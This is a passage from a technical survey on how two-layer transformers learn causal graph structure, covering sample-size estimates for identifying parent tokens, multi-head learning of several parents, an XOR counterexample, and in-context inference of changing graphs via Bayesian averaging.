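where C also depends on S and γ. In the repeating-or-alternating chain, with S = 2 and γ = 0.2, the requirement would be one million tokens even if C were 1. With the actual lead of 0.23 in place of the guaranteed one, the same calculation asks for about 75.

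The bound on the excess loss, log T/T_eff^(cγ), is even further from what the circuit needs. Suppose the first layer has learned a chain and the network simply counts transitions. With roughly equal frequencies, each row of the kernel gets about T/S observations. Estimating S probabilities from n observations, with a little smoothing to avoid zeros, costs about (S − 1)/(2n) in expected log loss, so the excess is about

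S(S − 1)/(2T).

With 1,000 tokens, that is 0.001 for two values and 0.045 for ten. It halves when the sequence doubles, whereas the proven bound halves only with a vastly longer sequence.

Sharp attention can in principle slow this convergence. Bohbot and colleagues show that for Gaussian tokens, the error shrinks only like 1/√(log n) in the limit where all attention goes to the highest score, because the output then depends on increasingly rare, extreme tokens. In this task, tokens take only S values, so about one position in S ties for the highest score. The second layer averages over all these positions, so sharpening its attention does not make the relevant observations rarer.

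### How many training sequences

Both theorems of Nichani and colleagues use the population gradient, so they don't establish how many sequences are enough for recovery. If every batch was new, each run in the main experiments used about 134 million sequences, which may be far more than recovery requires.

The matching formula for the parent score allows an estimate. Let N be the number of training sequences and suppose that μ is uniform. Each sequence then contributes

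S · 1(s_j = s_T) · (S · 1(s_i = y) − 1)

to the average that estimates g(i, j), where y is the answer to the query. For independent tokens this quantity has mean 0 and variance S(S − 1), so the average has a standard error of about S/√N. If Δ is the gap between the two highest scores, the error must stay below about Δ in all of the roughly T²/2 comparisons between a parent and its competitors. The chance of a large error falls exponentially in N, so covering all comparisons costs only a logarithm:

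N ≈ S² log T/Δ², up to a constant.

Replacing Δ with the guaranteed lead turns this into S⁴ log T/γ⁶. When μ is not uniform, the corrected lead γ⁴/(2S²) applies and rare answers carry more weight. Together, these two changes give a worst case of order S⁶ log T/γ⁹.

The constant can be computed for the repeating-or-alternating chain, where the parent's closest competitor is the great-grandparent. The parent's contribution exceeds the great-grandparent's by 0.23 on average, and the difference has variance 0.67. By Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded variables, about 560 sequences are enough to identify every parent in a chain of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.99. Doubling the chain's length adds about 44 sequences. With the guaranteed lead of 0.002 in place of 0.23, the same calculation gives 6.4 million sequences.

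For graphs in general, the number of sequences needed must grow with log T. Suppose every position but the first has a parent, which is equally likely to be any earlier position. Identifying all the parents among 1,000 positions then takes about 8,500 bits. A sequence of two-valued tokens and its answer together hold at most 1,001 bits, so no method can succeed reliably with fewer than nine sequences.

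The estimate concerns the ranking of the scores, but it also bears on training because, to first order in β₀, the stage-one loss is linear in the attention weights. On a fixed set of N sequences, gradient descent therefore follows the same equations as before, with the estimated scores in place of the exact ones. If the parent has the highest estimated score by a clear margin, its attention grows as in the proof. The small β₀ shrinks signal and sampling noise equally, so training needs more steps or a larger learning rate, but no extra data. Halving the gap at most doubles the number of steps in the earlier bound, but quadruples the number of sequences needed.

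More sequences do not make up for short ones. Sampling noise shrinks with N, but using μ̂ in place of μ introduces a bias that remains in the population gradient. On the star, this bias removes the whole signal, so the gradient stays close to zero even when averaged over more stars.

Later analyses have mostly left the number of sequences open. Chen and colleagues also study training on the population loss, for chains in which a token may depend on several predecessors. Cheng and colleagues come closer to analyzing finite data, but with their own training objective. They assume that "sufficiently many" sequences give estimates of their scores to within ε, and prove convergence when ε is below a quarter of the information gap. For the member of their family that matches the parent score, they show that accurate estimates are possible when there are enough sequences and they are long enough.

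Their method recovered the whole graph on five datasets of 10,000 samples each, all drawn from a single fixed kernel with three values and two parents per token. Two classical search algorithms that were also given the order of the positions did the same, while three other standard methods made errors on the same data.

### What general learning bounds say

General results about transformers or next-token prediction do not measure how much data is needed to recover the hidden graph. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) determines the VC dimension of transformers, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of networks can label in every possible way. The VC dimension governs how many examples guarantee that a network that fits the training data also predicts well. For depth L and W weights, it is at most of order L W log(TW), with a nearly matching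 lower bound.

The reduced model has about half a million weights at T = 1,000 and S = 2. With all constants set to 1, the bound gives about 20 million examples for a network of that size and depth 2, compared with 560 for ranking the scores in the example. The bound is much larger because it covers the worst case over all tasks and all ways of fitting the data. With the parent scores, recovery only requires a separate choice among at most T candidates in each row. Yang and colleagues also assume hard attention and set aside how training finds a good fit. Their result doesn't establish whether the fitted network attends to parents.

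Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, treat the two kinds of sample together. They consider N independent sequences of length T and bound the expected difference between test loss and training loss by a multiple of

√(τ_min · I/(NT)).

Here I is the mutual information between the training data and the learned weights, and τ_min measures how slowly the influence of the chain's past states fades. For the two-state chain with λ = 0.8, τ_min is about 28. Apart from the effect of τ_min, the bound depends on the amount of data only through the product NT, so a token in an existing sequence counts as much as a token in a new one.

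This works because one fixed process generates all the sequences in their setting, so a longer sequence gives more information about the same process. But in the causal-graph task, a longer sequence adds new positions with unknown parents and still contains only one draw of the kernel and one query with its answer. A single sequence is therefore not enough to recover an arbitrary graph, however long it is.

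A bound on the loss is also a weak test of recovery, because in the two-stage procedure the loss hardly changes while the first layer learns the graph.

### Learning a tree when the kernel stays fixed

The closest proven sample bounds concern the Chow–Liu algorithm, which receives N independent samples from one distribution. In the two-state case with positive λ, it must tell the parent's correlation λ from the grandparent's λ². The two candidates differ in only a share (1 − λ)/2 of the samples, and this gives a requirement of about

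N ≈ log T/(λ²(1 − λ)), up to a constant.

The parent is hard to detect when dependence is weak and hard to tell from the grandparent when dependence is strong. In *Learning a Tree-Structured Ising Model in Order to Make Predictions*, Bresler and Karzand (2020) proved a bound of this form for trees whose correlations vary from arrow to arrow. In their bound, the weakest correlation determines the factor corresponding to λ², and the strongest determines the one corresponding to 1 − λ. They also showed that predicting small groups of variables accurately takes far fewer samples than recovering the exact tree, because the candidates that are hardest to tell apart are nearly interchangeable. Similarly, at λ = ±0.99, a transformer that attended to great-grandparents everywhere would predict almost as well, giving the likelier answer a probability of 0.985 instead of 0.995.

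Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu*, sought a tree that can approximate the true distribution to within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε, rather than the exact tree. If the true distribution is itself tree-structured, S³T/ε samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't require a gap between the best and second-best candidate. It grows in proportion to T because it controls the error of the joint distribution, which adds up over the variables.

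Neither bound applies when each sequence has a new kernel, because pooling the sequences distorts the dependences between tokens. In the repeating-or-alternating chain, Chow–Liu would fail to find the graph's arrows even with infinitely many sequences.

Using the query and its answer lets the gradient avoid this problem, but it requires more data. A single answer has a correlation of only |λ| with whether the current sequence repeats or alternates. The signal from the parent therefore shrinks from |λ| to λ², and the number of sequences needed to detect it grows by a factor of about 1/λ².

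When dependence is strong, little extra data is needed, and the cancellation of the grandparent's score can even outweigh the increase. At T = 1,000, the same inequality as before gives about 680 samples for Chow–Liu with λ fixed at 0.8, compared with 560 sequences for the gradient's ranking with λ = ±0.8. When |λ| = 0.1, Chow–Liu needs about 8,100 samples and the gradient's ranking about 720,000 sequences. The other parent-child pairs in a long sequence would give a much more reliable estimate of its kernel than one answer does, but the first layer cannot use them until it has learned which pairs they are.

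## Tokens with several parents

So far, every token has had at most one parent, so one attention head in the first layer was enough to record it. In many sequences, though, tokens have several parents. In a 3-gram model, for example, each token depends on the two tokens before it. A head that attends to one position records only one of these values. If it splits its attention between both, it records their average, which loses their order. The network therefore needs several heads, and training has to make them attend to different parents.

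### One head for each parent

Nichani and colleagues extend their task to graphs in which each position is either a root or has exactly k parents. Roots are drawn uniformly from the S values. Any other token is drawn from π(· | a_1, …, a_k), where a_1, …, a_k are its parents' values in order of position. The kernel is a table with S^k rows, and each sequence still gets a new one. The target, at position T + 1, now has k parents in the input, whose values serve in place of the single query token. The network has to learn where these parents are.

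A two-layer transformer with k heads in the first layer can solve this task. At every position i before T, head ℓ copies the value of the ℓ-th parent of i. At position T, where the network makes its prediction, head ℓ copies the value of the ℓ-th parent of the target. The second layer compares the values copied at i with those copied at T, head by head, and gives position i a score of β₂ times the number of parents that match. As β₂ grows, attention concentrates on the positions where all k parents match, and the output approaches the frequency of each value among those positions. This is the earlier counting circuit with k parent values instead of one.

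The record at position T always matches itself perfectly, so the average wrongly includes the last token as an observation. This error matters more as the number of parents, k, grows, because a sequence contains only about T/S^k observations per row of the kernel. With T = 1,000 and S = 10, that is about ten observations with two parents and one with three. If no other position matches in full, the circuit predicts the last token's value with certainty.

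This problem is less severe when the weights are finite. D'Angelo and colleagues show that a position matching on m of the k parents then gets weight exp(β₂m), so partial matches also contribute to the forecast. How much they should contribute depends on the prior. In one of their experiments, rows of the kernel that shared the most recent token tended to be similar, and the trained networks gave more weight to a match on that token than on the older one.

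When tokens have several parents, each first-layer head must play the same role at every position, because the second layer compares what head 1 recorded at position i with what it recorded at position T. If head 1 recorded the earlier parent at some positions and the later parent at others, the network would compare the wrong values, unless the kernel treated both parents alike. This constraint did not exist with one parent, where each row of A⁽¹⁾ could find its parent independently of the others.

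Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers with k heads in each layer on three graphs:

- k = 2, with the two preceding tokens as parents
- k = 2, with the preceding token and the token at position ⌊(i − 1)/2⌋, about halfway back to the start, as parents
- k = 3, with the three preceding tokens as parents

In all three graphs, each first-layer head learned to attend to one parent of every position, and together the heads covered the graph. The second graph is the most informative because the distance to the halfway parent varies by position, so the head had to learn where to attend for each one separately. D'Angelo and colleagues found a similar split on chains with two parents and five values, where one head copied the previous token and the other copied the token before it, both in disentangled transformers and in standard ones with MLPs.

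### Why identical heads stay identical

When each token has one parent, training could start with all attention weights at zero. With several heads, this start fails. If two heads have the same weights and the later layers treat their outputs alike, both heads receive the same gradient, so they stay equal throughout training and the second adds no information. Nichani and colleagues therefore initialized the attention matrices with small random numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and report that this was necessary to break the symmetry.

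Random numbers make the heads different, but they do not by themselves make the heads attend to different parents. Suppose the second layer is weak, as it was at the start of the single-parent proof. Its score for a position is a sum of matches, one per head, and the prediction is linear in that score to first order in β₂. To that order, the change in the loss is also a sum of one term per head, so each head's gradient doesn't depend on the other heads. Each head would reduce the loss most by attending to the parent that is most useful on its own, even if another head already records that parent. Products of two heads' matches, which reward covering both parents, appear only at order β₂².

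Nichani and colleagues leave the analysis of these dynamics to future work. Two later papers prove convergence for tokens with several parents, but both build in the difference between the heads beforehand, one through the starting weights and the other through the training objective.

### Parents at fixed distances

Chen and colleagues study chains in which every token has its parents at the same lags, where a lag of 2 means two positions back. Each first-layer head has one trainable number per lag, within a window of M lags that must reach further back than the most distant parent. These numbers are shared across positions, so a head that attends to lag 2 does so at every position, which solves the problem of consistent roles.

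Between the two attention layers, their model has a feed-forward network that selects combinations of heads. For every set R of heads, up to a maximum size, it has a trainable weight, and p_R is that set's share of the total of the squared weights. If head h copies lag h, the second layer gives position i the score

a · Σ_R p_R · 1(the tokens at the lags in R match those of the target),

where a is a single trainable number that plays the part of β₂. A set counts as matching only if all of its lags match. The products of heads that were missing at first order in the previous model are therefore present from the start.

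While a is small, the share of a set grows faster the higher its modified χ²-mutual information:

Ĩ(R) = E_π[ Σ_x P(x)² ( Σ_{s′} P(s′ | x)²/μ(s′) − 1 ) ].

Here x runs over the possible combinations of values at the lags in R. The expression in large brackets measures how far knowing x shifts the distribution of the next token. Ordinary χ²-mutual information would weight this expression by P(x), the probability that the target has history x. The second factor P(x) is the probability that a position in the context also has this history, since without such a position there is nothing to match. The single-parent gradient contained the same factor as 1/S, which made no difference because it was the same for every candidate.

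With sets of different sizes it does make a difference. If all combinations of values at the lags in R are equally likely, P(x) is S^(−|R|), where |R| is the number of lags in the set, and

Ĩ(R) = I_χ²(R)/S^|R|.

Each additional lag thus divides the information by S, so two parents have a higher value than one only if together they carry more than S times as much information. Chen and colleagues derive two cases in which the true parents have the highest value: when each token has one parent, and when the designer knows the number of parents and allows only sets of that size. Otherwise, they note, the network may select only some of the parents, or informative tokens that are not parents.

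The network can miss a parent even when tokens take only two values, a and b. Suppose a token repeats the value at lag 2 with probability 0.95 if the token at lag 1 is a, and with probability 0.55 if it is b. Both lags are parents, and their joint χ²-information is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41. The token at lag 2 alone has 0.25, since it matches the next token three times in four, and the token at lag 1 alone has none. The pair's modified information is 0.41/4 = 0.10, against 0.25/2 = 0.125 for lag 2, so the network selects lag 2 and ignores lag 1. It would select both only if their joint χ²-information were above 0.50.

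The size penalty arises because the second layer is weak at the start of training. A small a shifts the prediction in proportion to the share of positions that match, which favours sets that match often. Once a is large, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the matching positions, however few, and frequency no longer matters. Chen and colleagues instead present the penalty as a compromise between information and the difficulty of finding exact matches in a short sequence. But the formula does not contain the sequence length T, so the penalty is just as large in a sequence long enough to estimate every row of the kernel.

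Random kernels usually pass the test, but only narrowly. Suppose the parents are independent and uniform, and the rows of the kernel are independent draws from one distribution. If a token has two parents, its distribution given only one of them is an average of S rows, and such averages differ from each other much less than single rows do. Averaged over kernels, the pair carries exactly S + 1 times the information of either parent, just above the required S. In general, a set containing m of the k parents has modified information proportional to 1 − S^(−m). The full set therefore ranks first, but its lead over a set missing one parent shrinks quickly as k grows. For S = 10, the lead is 10 percent with two parents and 0.9 percent with three. In a chain the parents are not independent, so these figures are only a guide.

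### Three stages and a generous start

The proof of Chen and colleagues trains the model on the population loss in three stages, with all other weights frozen. If a₀ is the starting value of a, and Δ is the gap between the highest modified information and the next highest, the stages proceed as follows:

1. The feed-forward network selects a set. The remaining share of all other sets shrinks exponentially, and the stage takes time of order log T/(a₀Δ).
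2. Each head in the selected set concentrates on its own lag. The attention still missing shrinks in inverse proportion to time, and the stage takes time of order T/(a₀Δ).
3. The second layer sharpens. The growth of a is fast at first and then slow, until a reaches (log T)/8.

The final predictions differ from those of exact counting on the selected set by at most order T^(−1/8). The paper says that *a* eventually grows logarithmically, but the rate printed in its theorem, 1/*a*, would make it grow like the square root of time. Logarithmic growth is consistent with the exponential slowdown in the single-parent case.

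Because the speeds are so different, Chen and colleagues expect the stages to appear in the same order when all weights train together. However, the second stage depends heavily on the starting point. The theorem assumes that head h already attends more to lag h than to the other lags, by a margin that they describe as a slight breaking of the symmetry. But with three heads and a window of three lags, putting the required margin into the softmax shows that each head must start with almost 99 percent of its attention on its own lag. The heads therefore copy every lag in the window from the start and the feed-forward network selects among the copies, so the heads do not have to divide the parents among themselves.

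The simulation used a weaker start of about 91 percent. Tokens took three values, sequences were 100 tokens long, and each token's parents were at lags 1 and 2. The model had three heads and considered sets of at most two lags. The kernels came from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.01, so most rows were almost deterministic. Under this prior, the true pair of lags has the highest modified information. In staged training on 9,000 sequences, the share of the true pair rose to nearly one. The heads for lags 1 and 2 then sharpened, while the head for lag 3 did not change because the selected set did not include that lag.

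For joint training, Chen and colleagues also added trainable query, key and value matrices to the first layer. The set of lags 2 and 3 dominated at first, although lag 3 is not a parent. The true pair later overtook it and the loss fell sharply, but the pair's share levelled off at about 0.6, with two other sets at about 0.2 each. The theorem's exponential selection of one set therefore fits the staged procedure better than it fits joint training. However, joint training corrected a wrong choice, which the staged procedure cannot do once it has frozen the feed-forward network.

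### A separate objective for each head

Fixed lags exclude most graphs. Cheng and colleagues allow any directed acyclic graph in which each position is a root or has k parents, and return to attention matrices with a separate entry for every pair of positions. Their model is a single attention layer with k heads. It makes no predictions. Gradient ascent instead maximises

(1/(kT)) Σ_ℓ Σ_{i,j} I^ℓ(i, j) · w_ℓ(i, j),

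where w_ℓ(i, j) is the attention of head ℓ from i to j, and I^ℓ(i, j) is a score that the designer computes beforehand.

The mutual information between the tokens at i and j, the obvious score, is the same for every head, so all heads move to the most informative position and miss the other parents. Cheng and colleagues call this failure head collapse and demonstrated it with two heads on a graph of ten positions. With both the Kullback–Leibler and the χ² version of mutual information, the two heads learned identical patterns and found only one parent per position. Random starting weights would not help. The objective is linear in the attention weights, so each head does best by putting all its weight on the highest score, regardless of the other heads. Under the loss for predicting the next token, by contrast, a second head that records a new parent can improve the prediction.

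To separate the heads, Cheng and colleagues assign to each one a marginal kernel π^ℓ(s′ | s), the probability of a child's value given its ℓ-th parent's value, averaged over the other parents. Write r(s, s′) for the probability of finding s at j and s′ at i, divided by what it would be if the tokens were independent. The kernel-guided mutual information is then

I^ℓ(i, j) = E_π[ Σ_{s,s′} μ(s) π^ℓ(s′ | s) · f(r(s, s′))/r(s, s′) ],

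for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. If j is the ℓ-th parent of i, the weights μ(s)π^ℓ(s′ | s) are the actual joint probabilities, and the formula reduces to the ordinary mutual information for f. If the tokens are independent, r is 1 everywhere and the score is zero.

For f(z) = z² − z, the last factor becomes r − 1, which gives the parent score g again, with the marginal kernel in place of π. For f(z) = z log z, the factor is log r, and the score equals a term that does not depend on j minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution μ(s)π^ℓ(s′ | s) to the actual joint distribution of the tokens at j and i. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, so head ℓ finds the position whose relation to i is closest to that of an ℓ-th parent. This is the basis of the recovery theorem, which states that under the Kullback–Leibler version each head converges to its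 own parent.

The argument replaces the data processing inequality, which ranks candidates by how informative they are and so cannot tell one parent from another. It requires the k marginal kernels to differ, since two heads with the same kernel would have the same objective. It also requires each position's parents to follow the joint distribution that the marginal kernel averages over, which is the stationary distribution of k consecutive tokens in a chain with kernel π. General graphs do not guarantee this, so the proof covers fewer graphs than the theorem's wording suggests. In the ten-position graph used in the experiments, for example, positions 1 and 2 are roots drawn from that distribution, and position 3 is their child. The parents of position 4 are positions 1 and 3, which in general have a different joint distribution.

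Head collapse can still occur in the χ² version. Suppose a child has two independent parents, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and its average value is 0.6 times one parent plus 0.3 times the other. In the χ² version, the head assigned to the weaker parent has a score of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the stronger parent and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the weaker one, so both heads attend to the stronger parent. In the Kullback–Leibler version, the same head has a score of 0.046 for the weaker parent and −0.015 for the stronger one, because the stronger parent's influence does not fit the weaker parent's kernel. Cheng and colleagues do not claim recovery for the χ² version, although it succeeded in their experiments.

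### How fast the heads converge, and what they were given

Since each head has its own objective, all attention weights can start at zero. Head ℓ gives its highest-scoring candidate at position i a weight above 1 − α after at most about

(4kT/(ηΔ)) · ( i log i + (1/α) log(1/α) )

steps, where η is the learning rate and Δ is now the gap between the two highest scores for that head and position. The two terms reflect the slow start and the slow finish known from the single-parent case. For all positions together, the start takes order T² log T steps. In experiments on repeated copies of one graph, the number of steps grew in proportion to T² log T, and with other kernels in proportion to 1/Δ, as the bound predicts.

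The gap depends on the choice of f. Cheng and colleagues compared three versions on sequences of 100 tokens, and the χ² version had the largest gap and converged fastest. The Kullback–Leibler version, the only one with a recovery theorem, had the smallest gap and converged slowest.

The main experiment used the ten-position graph, which has 16 arrows, with three token values and one fixed kernel. Both versions recovered every arrow, including those at positions whose parents need not follow the distribution assumed in the proof, so the method tolerates some departure from that distribution. The Kullback–Leibler version used exact scores computed from the known distribution, so it tested only the training. The χ² version estimated its scores from data.

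Another run included positions with only one parent. The kernel for these positions was the two-parent kernel averaged over the missing parent. At two of the three single-parent positions, both heads attended to the parent. At the third, one head attended to the parent and the other spread its attention over irrelevant positions. The parents could still be identified by ignoring the head whose attention was spread out.

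Cheng and colleagues used two measures of accuracy in the comparison with five established methods mentioned earlier. The F1 score combines the share of found arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and is 1 for a perfect result. The structural Hamming distance is the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to obtain the true graph.

| Method | Knows the order of positions | F1 score | Structural Hamming distance | Time in seconds |
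|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS (continuous optimisation) | Yes | 0.21 | 22.2 | 7.28 |
| PC (independence tests) | No | 0.27 | 11.6 | 0.10 |
| MMHC (tests, then greedy search) | No | 0.58 | 6.0 | 1.83 |
| Hill climbing (greedy search) | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | 1.13 |
| A* search | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Attention with kernel-guided information | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0.06 |

The comparison is uneven. PC and MMHC were not given the order of the positions, which reveals the direction of the arrows, so they had to infer the direction themselves. NOTEARS was given the order, but it uses a linear model, which suits categorical values poorly. The fair comparisons are with hill climbing and A* search, which took about twenty times as long as the attention method.

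The attention method also received the marginal kernels, which none of the other methods had. Each head therefore has a description of its parent's influence before training begins. To estimate the scores when kernels vary, Cheng and colleagues append k uniform tokens to every sequence, followed by an answer drawn from π given those tokens. The estimate for head ℓ counts how often the token at j matches the ℓ-th appended token and the token at i matches the answer. In the χ² version, this is the matching formula for the parent score, with the ℓ-th appended token as the query. (Strictly, it averages over uniform values of the other parents, not over their stationary distribution.) The appended tokens are in a known place and in the order of the parents, whereas in the task of Nichani and colleagues, finding the target's parents is part of the problem.

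Once the scores are available, taking the largest in each row would give the same graph without any gradient steps. The theorem shows that softmax attention can make this selection and how long it takes. It doesn't show that a transformer trained to predict the next token would compute such scores, or that different heads would learn different parents.

### A rule that neither parent reveals alone

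A single example puts both approaches under strain. Let tokens take the values +1 and −1, and let each be the product of the two before it, with occasional errors:

x_i = x_{i−1} · x_{i−2} · ε_i.

The noise ε_i is independent of everything earlier, equals +1 or −1, and has mean ρ. Without noise, a token is +1 if its parents agree and −1 if they differ. This is exclusive or (XOR) with the values relabeled. For ρ = 0.8, the rule holds 90 percent of the time.

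The two parents together predict the token well, with a χ²-information of ρ² = 0.64. Either parent alone reveals nothing, because the other is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and so leaves the product undetermined. Yet a token that is not a parent does carry information. Applying the rule to x_{i−1} as well gives

x_i = (x_{i−2} · x_{i−3} · ε_{i−1}) · x_{i−2} · ε_i = x_{i−3} · ε_{i−1} · ε_i,

since x_{i−2} appears twice and cancels. The token three positions back thus predicts the current one with correlation ρ², and its χ²-information is ρ⁴ = 0.41.

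The method of Cheng and colleagues cannot find these parents because it requires the two marginal kernels to differ, and here both are uniform. In the χ² version, the score is zero for every position, so the heads receive no signal. In the Kullback–Leibler version, the score is zero for both parents and for every other position independent of the token, but negative for lag 3, so attention moves away from lag 3 and spreads over the other positions. Ordinary mutual information does worse, since it makes all heads attend to lag 3. The limitation applies to any method that scores one candidate at a time, however much data it has.

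Chen and colleagues score sets, so their criterion can detect the pair. But the size penalty works against it. Their theory requires a window longer than the largest parental lag, so lag 3 is always among the candidates. With a window of three lags and ρ = 0.8, the values are:

| Lags in the set | χ²-information | Modified information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
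| 1 and 2 (the parents) | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

For the last row, the general formula gives ρ²(1 + ρ²)/8, or 0.13. Dividing the information by 2 for each lag would give 0.08, but that method doesn't apply here because the rule makes some combinations of three consecutive values more likely than others. In the other rows, all combinations are equally likely.

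The modified information is ρ²/4 for the parents and ρ⁴/2 for lag 3. Lag 3 therefore has the larger value when ρ² exceeds one half (ρ above about 0.71), so the criterion picks the parents only when the rule is less reliable. Varying the kernel doesn't change the result. If ρ is 0.8 in half of the sequences and −0.8 in the other half, all values in the table stay the same.

A network that matches on lag 3 gives the likelier value a probability of 0.82 in a long sequence, while matching on the true parents could give it 0.90. In staged training the mistake is permanent, because the feed-forward network learns what to match on while the second layer is weak and is not trained again.

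If the designer knows that there are two parents and allows only pairs, the true pair wins with 0.16 against 0.10. Joint training might also correct the choice. Once the second layer is sharp, nearly all its attention lies on positions that match at lag 3, so stronger matching on that lag no longer lowers the loss. Giving extra weight to positions that also match on the true pair still does, so the pair's share should begin to grow. The simulation in which a wrong pair dominated at first and then gave way to the parents is consistent with this, although its kernels were not of the XOR type.

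The k-head network of Nichani and colleagues has a similar problem. Its second layer adds up the heads' matches, so at first order in β₂ only single positions matter, and the only signal within the last three tokens comes from lag 3. The parents can be detected at order β₂², through the product of two heads' matches. The three graphs on which the network succeeded do not test this case, because their kernels were drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1, which usually makes each parent reveal something on its own. If two parents are independent and uniform, each alone reveals on average 1/(S + 1) of what they reveal together.

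## Graphs that change from one context to the next

So far, every sequence has had the same graph, so the first layer could store it in a position matrix. Suppose each input comes with a new graph, in which the parent of position i is equally likely to be any of the i − 1 earlier positions. A position matrix produces the same attention weights for every input, so on average the true parent gets at most 1/(i − 1) of the attention, which is no better than uniform attention. The network therefore has to infer the graph from the tokens.

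A single sequence gives only one pair of values for any two positions, which is little evidence of whether an arrow connects them. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts several sequences with the same graph into each prompt. Each prompt has its own random tree on T positions, rooted at position 1. It contains L example sequences generated from that tree, followed by a new one that the network must predict token by token. The kernel π stays the same throughout training. The task reverses that of Nichani and colleagues, in which the weights stored the graph and the network inferred the kernel from the context.

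### Averaging over the possible parents

Bayesian model averaging makes a prediction under each hypothesis and weights it by that hypothesis's probability given the data, its posterior probability. Here, the hypotheses for position i are the earlier positions j that could be its parent. Write s_i^l for the token at position i of example l. The probability of an example is a product with one factor per position, and only the factor for position i depends on which position is its parent. The other factors cancel, leaving

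P(p(i) = j | examples) = exp( Σ_l log π(s_i^l | s_j^l) ) / Σ_{k<i} exp( Σ_l log π(s_i^l | s_k^l) ).

This is a softmax of summed log-likelihoods. The forecast for position i of the new sequence is the average of the rows π(· | s_j), weighted by these probabilities, with s_j taken from the new sequence. Feder and Urbanke (2026) note in *Learning Source Structure* that no forecaster that sees the same tokens can have a lower expected log loss than the Bayesian one if the data come from the assumed family and prior.

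With T = 10 there are 362,880 possible trees, but the calculation doesn't have to list them because the order of the positions is known. *Being Bayesian about Network Structure* (Friedman, 2013) uses the same simplification for general networks. Given an order of the variables, its method sums efficiently over an exponential number of graphs. When the order is unknown, the method samples orders.

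The two-state kernel that repeats a value with probability 0.9 shows how the evidence adds up. Each additional example in which positions i and j agree multiplies the odds in favour of j by nine. The following five examples give these probabilities for the parent of position 4:

| Example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b | b | b |
| 2 | a | a | a | a |
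| 3 | b | a | a | a |
| 4 | b | b | b | b |
| 5 | b | b | a | a |
| Agreements with position 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Posterior probability | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 | – |

### Copying columns, then comparing them

Wei and colleagues show that a two-layer disentangled transformer can carry out this calculation. The first layer lines up the examples without encoding any of the graph's arrows. Its attention scores depend only on how far apart two tokens are within their sequences and how many sequences lie between them. Head k attends to the same position, k sequences back. With L heads, position i of the new sequence collects the whole column of values at position i in the examples. In the table, position 4 would collect b, a, a, b, a.

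The second layer compares the column at i with the column at each earlier position j. Its score is

a(i, j) = Σ_l W(s_j^l, s_i^l),

where W is a trainable S × S matrix. If W = log π, the softmax of these scores is exactly the posterior over parents. The layer then reads the tokens of the new sequence with these weights, and its value matrix turns them into a prediction. The scores must not use the token at i itself, since that is what the network has to predict, so they use only the copied values.

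The attention weights match the Bayesian method exactly, but the forecast differs slightly. The value matrix in this construction contains log π, and the training loss applies a softmax to the output. When attention is spread over several candidate parents, the network therefore averages the logarithms of their forecasts instead of the forecasts themselves. If two candidates have posterior probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and hold different values, the Bayesian forecast gives the more likely token a probability of 0.82, while the network gives it 0.85. The difference disappears once the attention settles on one parent.

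### How many examples are enough

Wei and colleagues prove that the attention on the true parent approaches one as L grows. The average log-likelihood per example of candidate j is E[log π(s_i | s_j)]. This is at most the mutual information of s_i and s_j minus the entropy of s_i, with equality at the parent. A strict form of the data processing inequality then implies that the parent has the highest average log-likelihood. The proof allows the distribution of values to differ between positions, so the chain need not be stationary.

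The theorem describes the limit but does not specify how large L must be. For the repeating two-state kernel, the parent's closest competitor is again the grandparent. Their values differ in only one example in ten, and only those examples help to tell them apart. If these two were the only candidates, the average posterior probability of the true parent would be 0.53 after one example, 0.73 after ten and 0.97 after fifty. The chance that the grandparent fits at least as well as the parent is at most 0.96^L, which falls below 1 percent at 113 examples.

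A kernel that usually switches values needs fewer examples. The grandparent then usually has the same value as the token, which is evidence that it isn't the parent. The parent's log-likelihood exceeds the grandparent's by an average of 1.58 per example, compared with 0.18 for the repeating kernel. The great-grandparent becomes the hardest to tell from the parent, with an average difference of 0.32 per example.

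*A Large-Deviation Analysis of the Maximum-Likelihood Learning of Markov Tree Structures* (2009) derives the exact exponential rate at which errors become rarer when the probabilities on the tree are also unknown. It finds that the most likely wrong tree differs from the true one by a single edge, as happens when a parent is confused with a grandparent.

### The gradient with respect to the scores

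To study how training might find this circuit, Wei and colleagues fix the first layer in its constructed form and build the kernel into the output. They start W at zero, so that position i attends equally to all earlier positions. For a given graph, they then calculate how the expected log-probability of the correct token changes with the attention score a(i, j). If the chain is stationary and the untrained network outputs μ, the derivative is

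(1/(i − 1)) · ( E[ π(s_i | s_j)/μ(s_i) ] − 1 ).

The expression in the large brackets is the fixed-graph task's parent score g(i, j) for a single kernel. It is therefore again largest at the parent, where it equals the χ²-mutual information. The second copy of the kernel now comes from the output, which already contains π, instead of from a query and its answer.

The assumption that the untrained network outputs μ holds only approximately, because uniform attention averages the rows π(· | s_j) over the earlier positions. This average can be far from μ near the start of a sequence. In a footnote, Wei and colleagues replace the assumption with an error term of order 1/√T_eff, taken from Nichani and colleagues' proof.

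Training changes W, which all pairs of positions and all graphs share. The network computes the scores a(i, j) from W anew for each prompt, so the scores cannot store a gradient that points to the parent. By the chain rule, each pair (i, j) changes the entry W(s, s′) in proportion to the derivative with respect to a(i, j) and to the number of examples with s at j and s′ at i.

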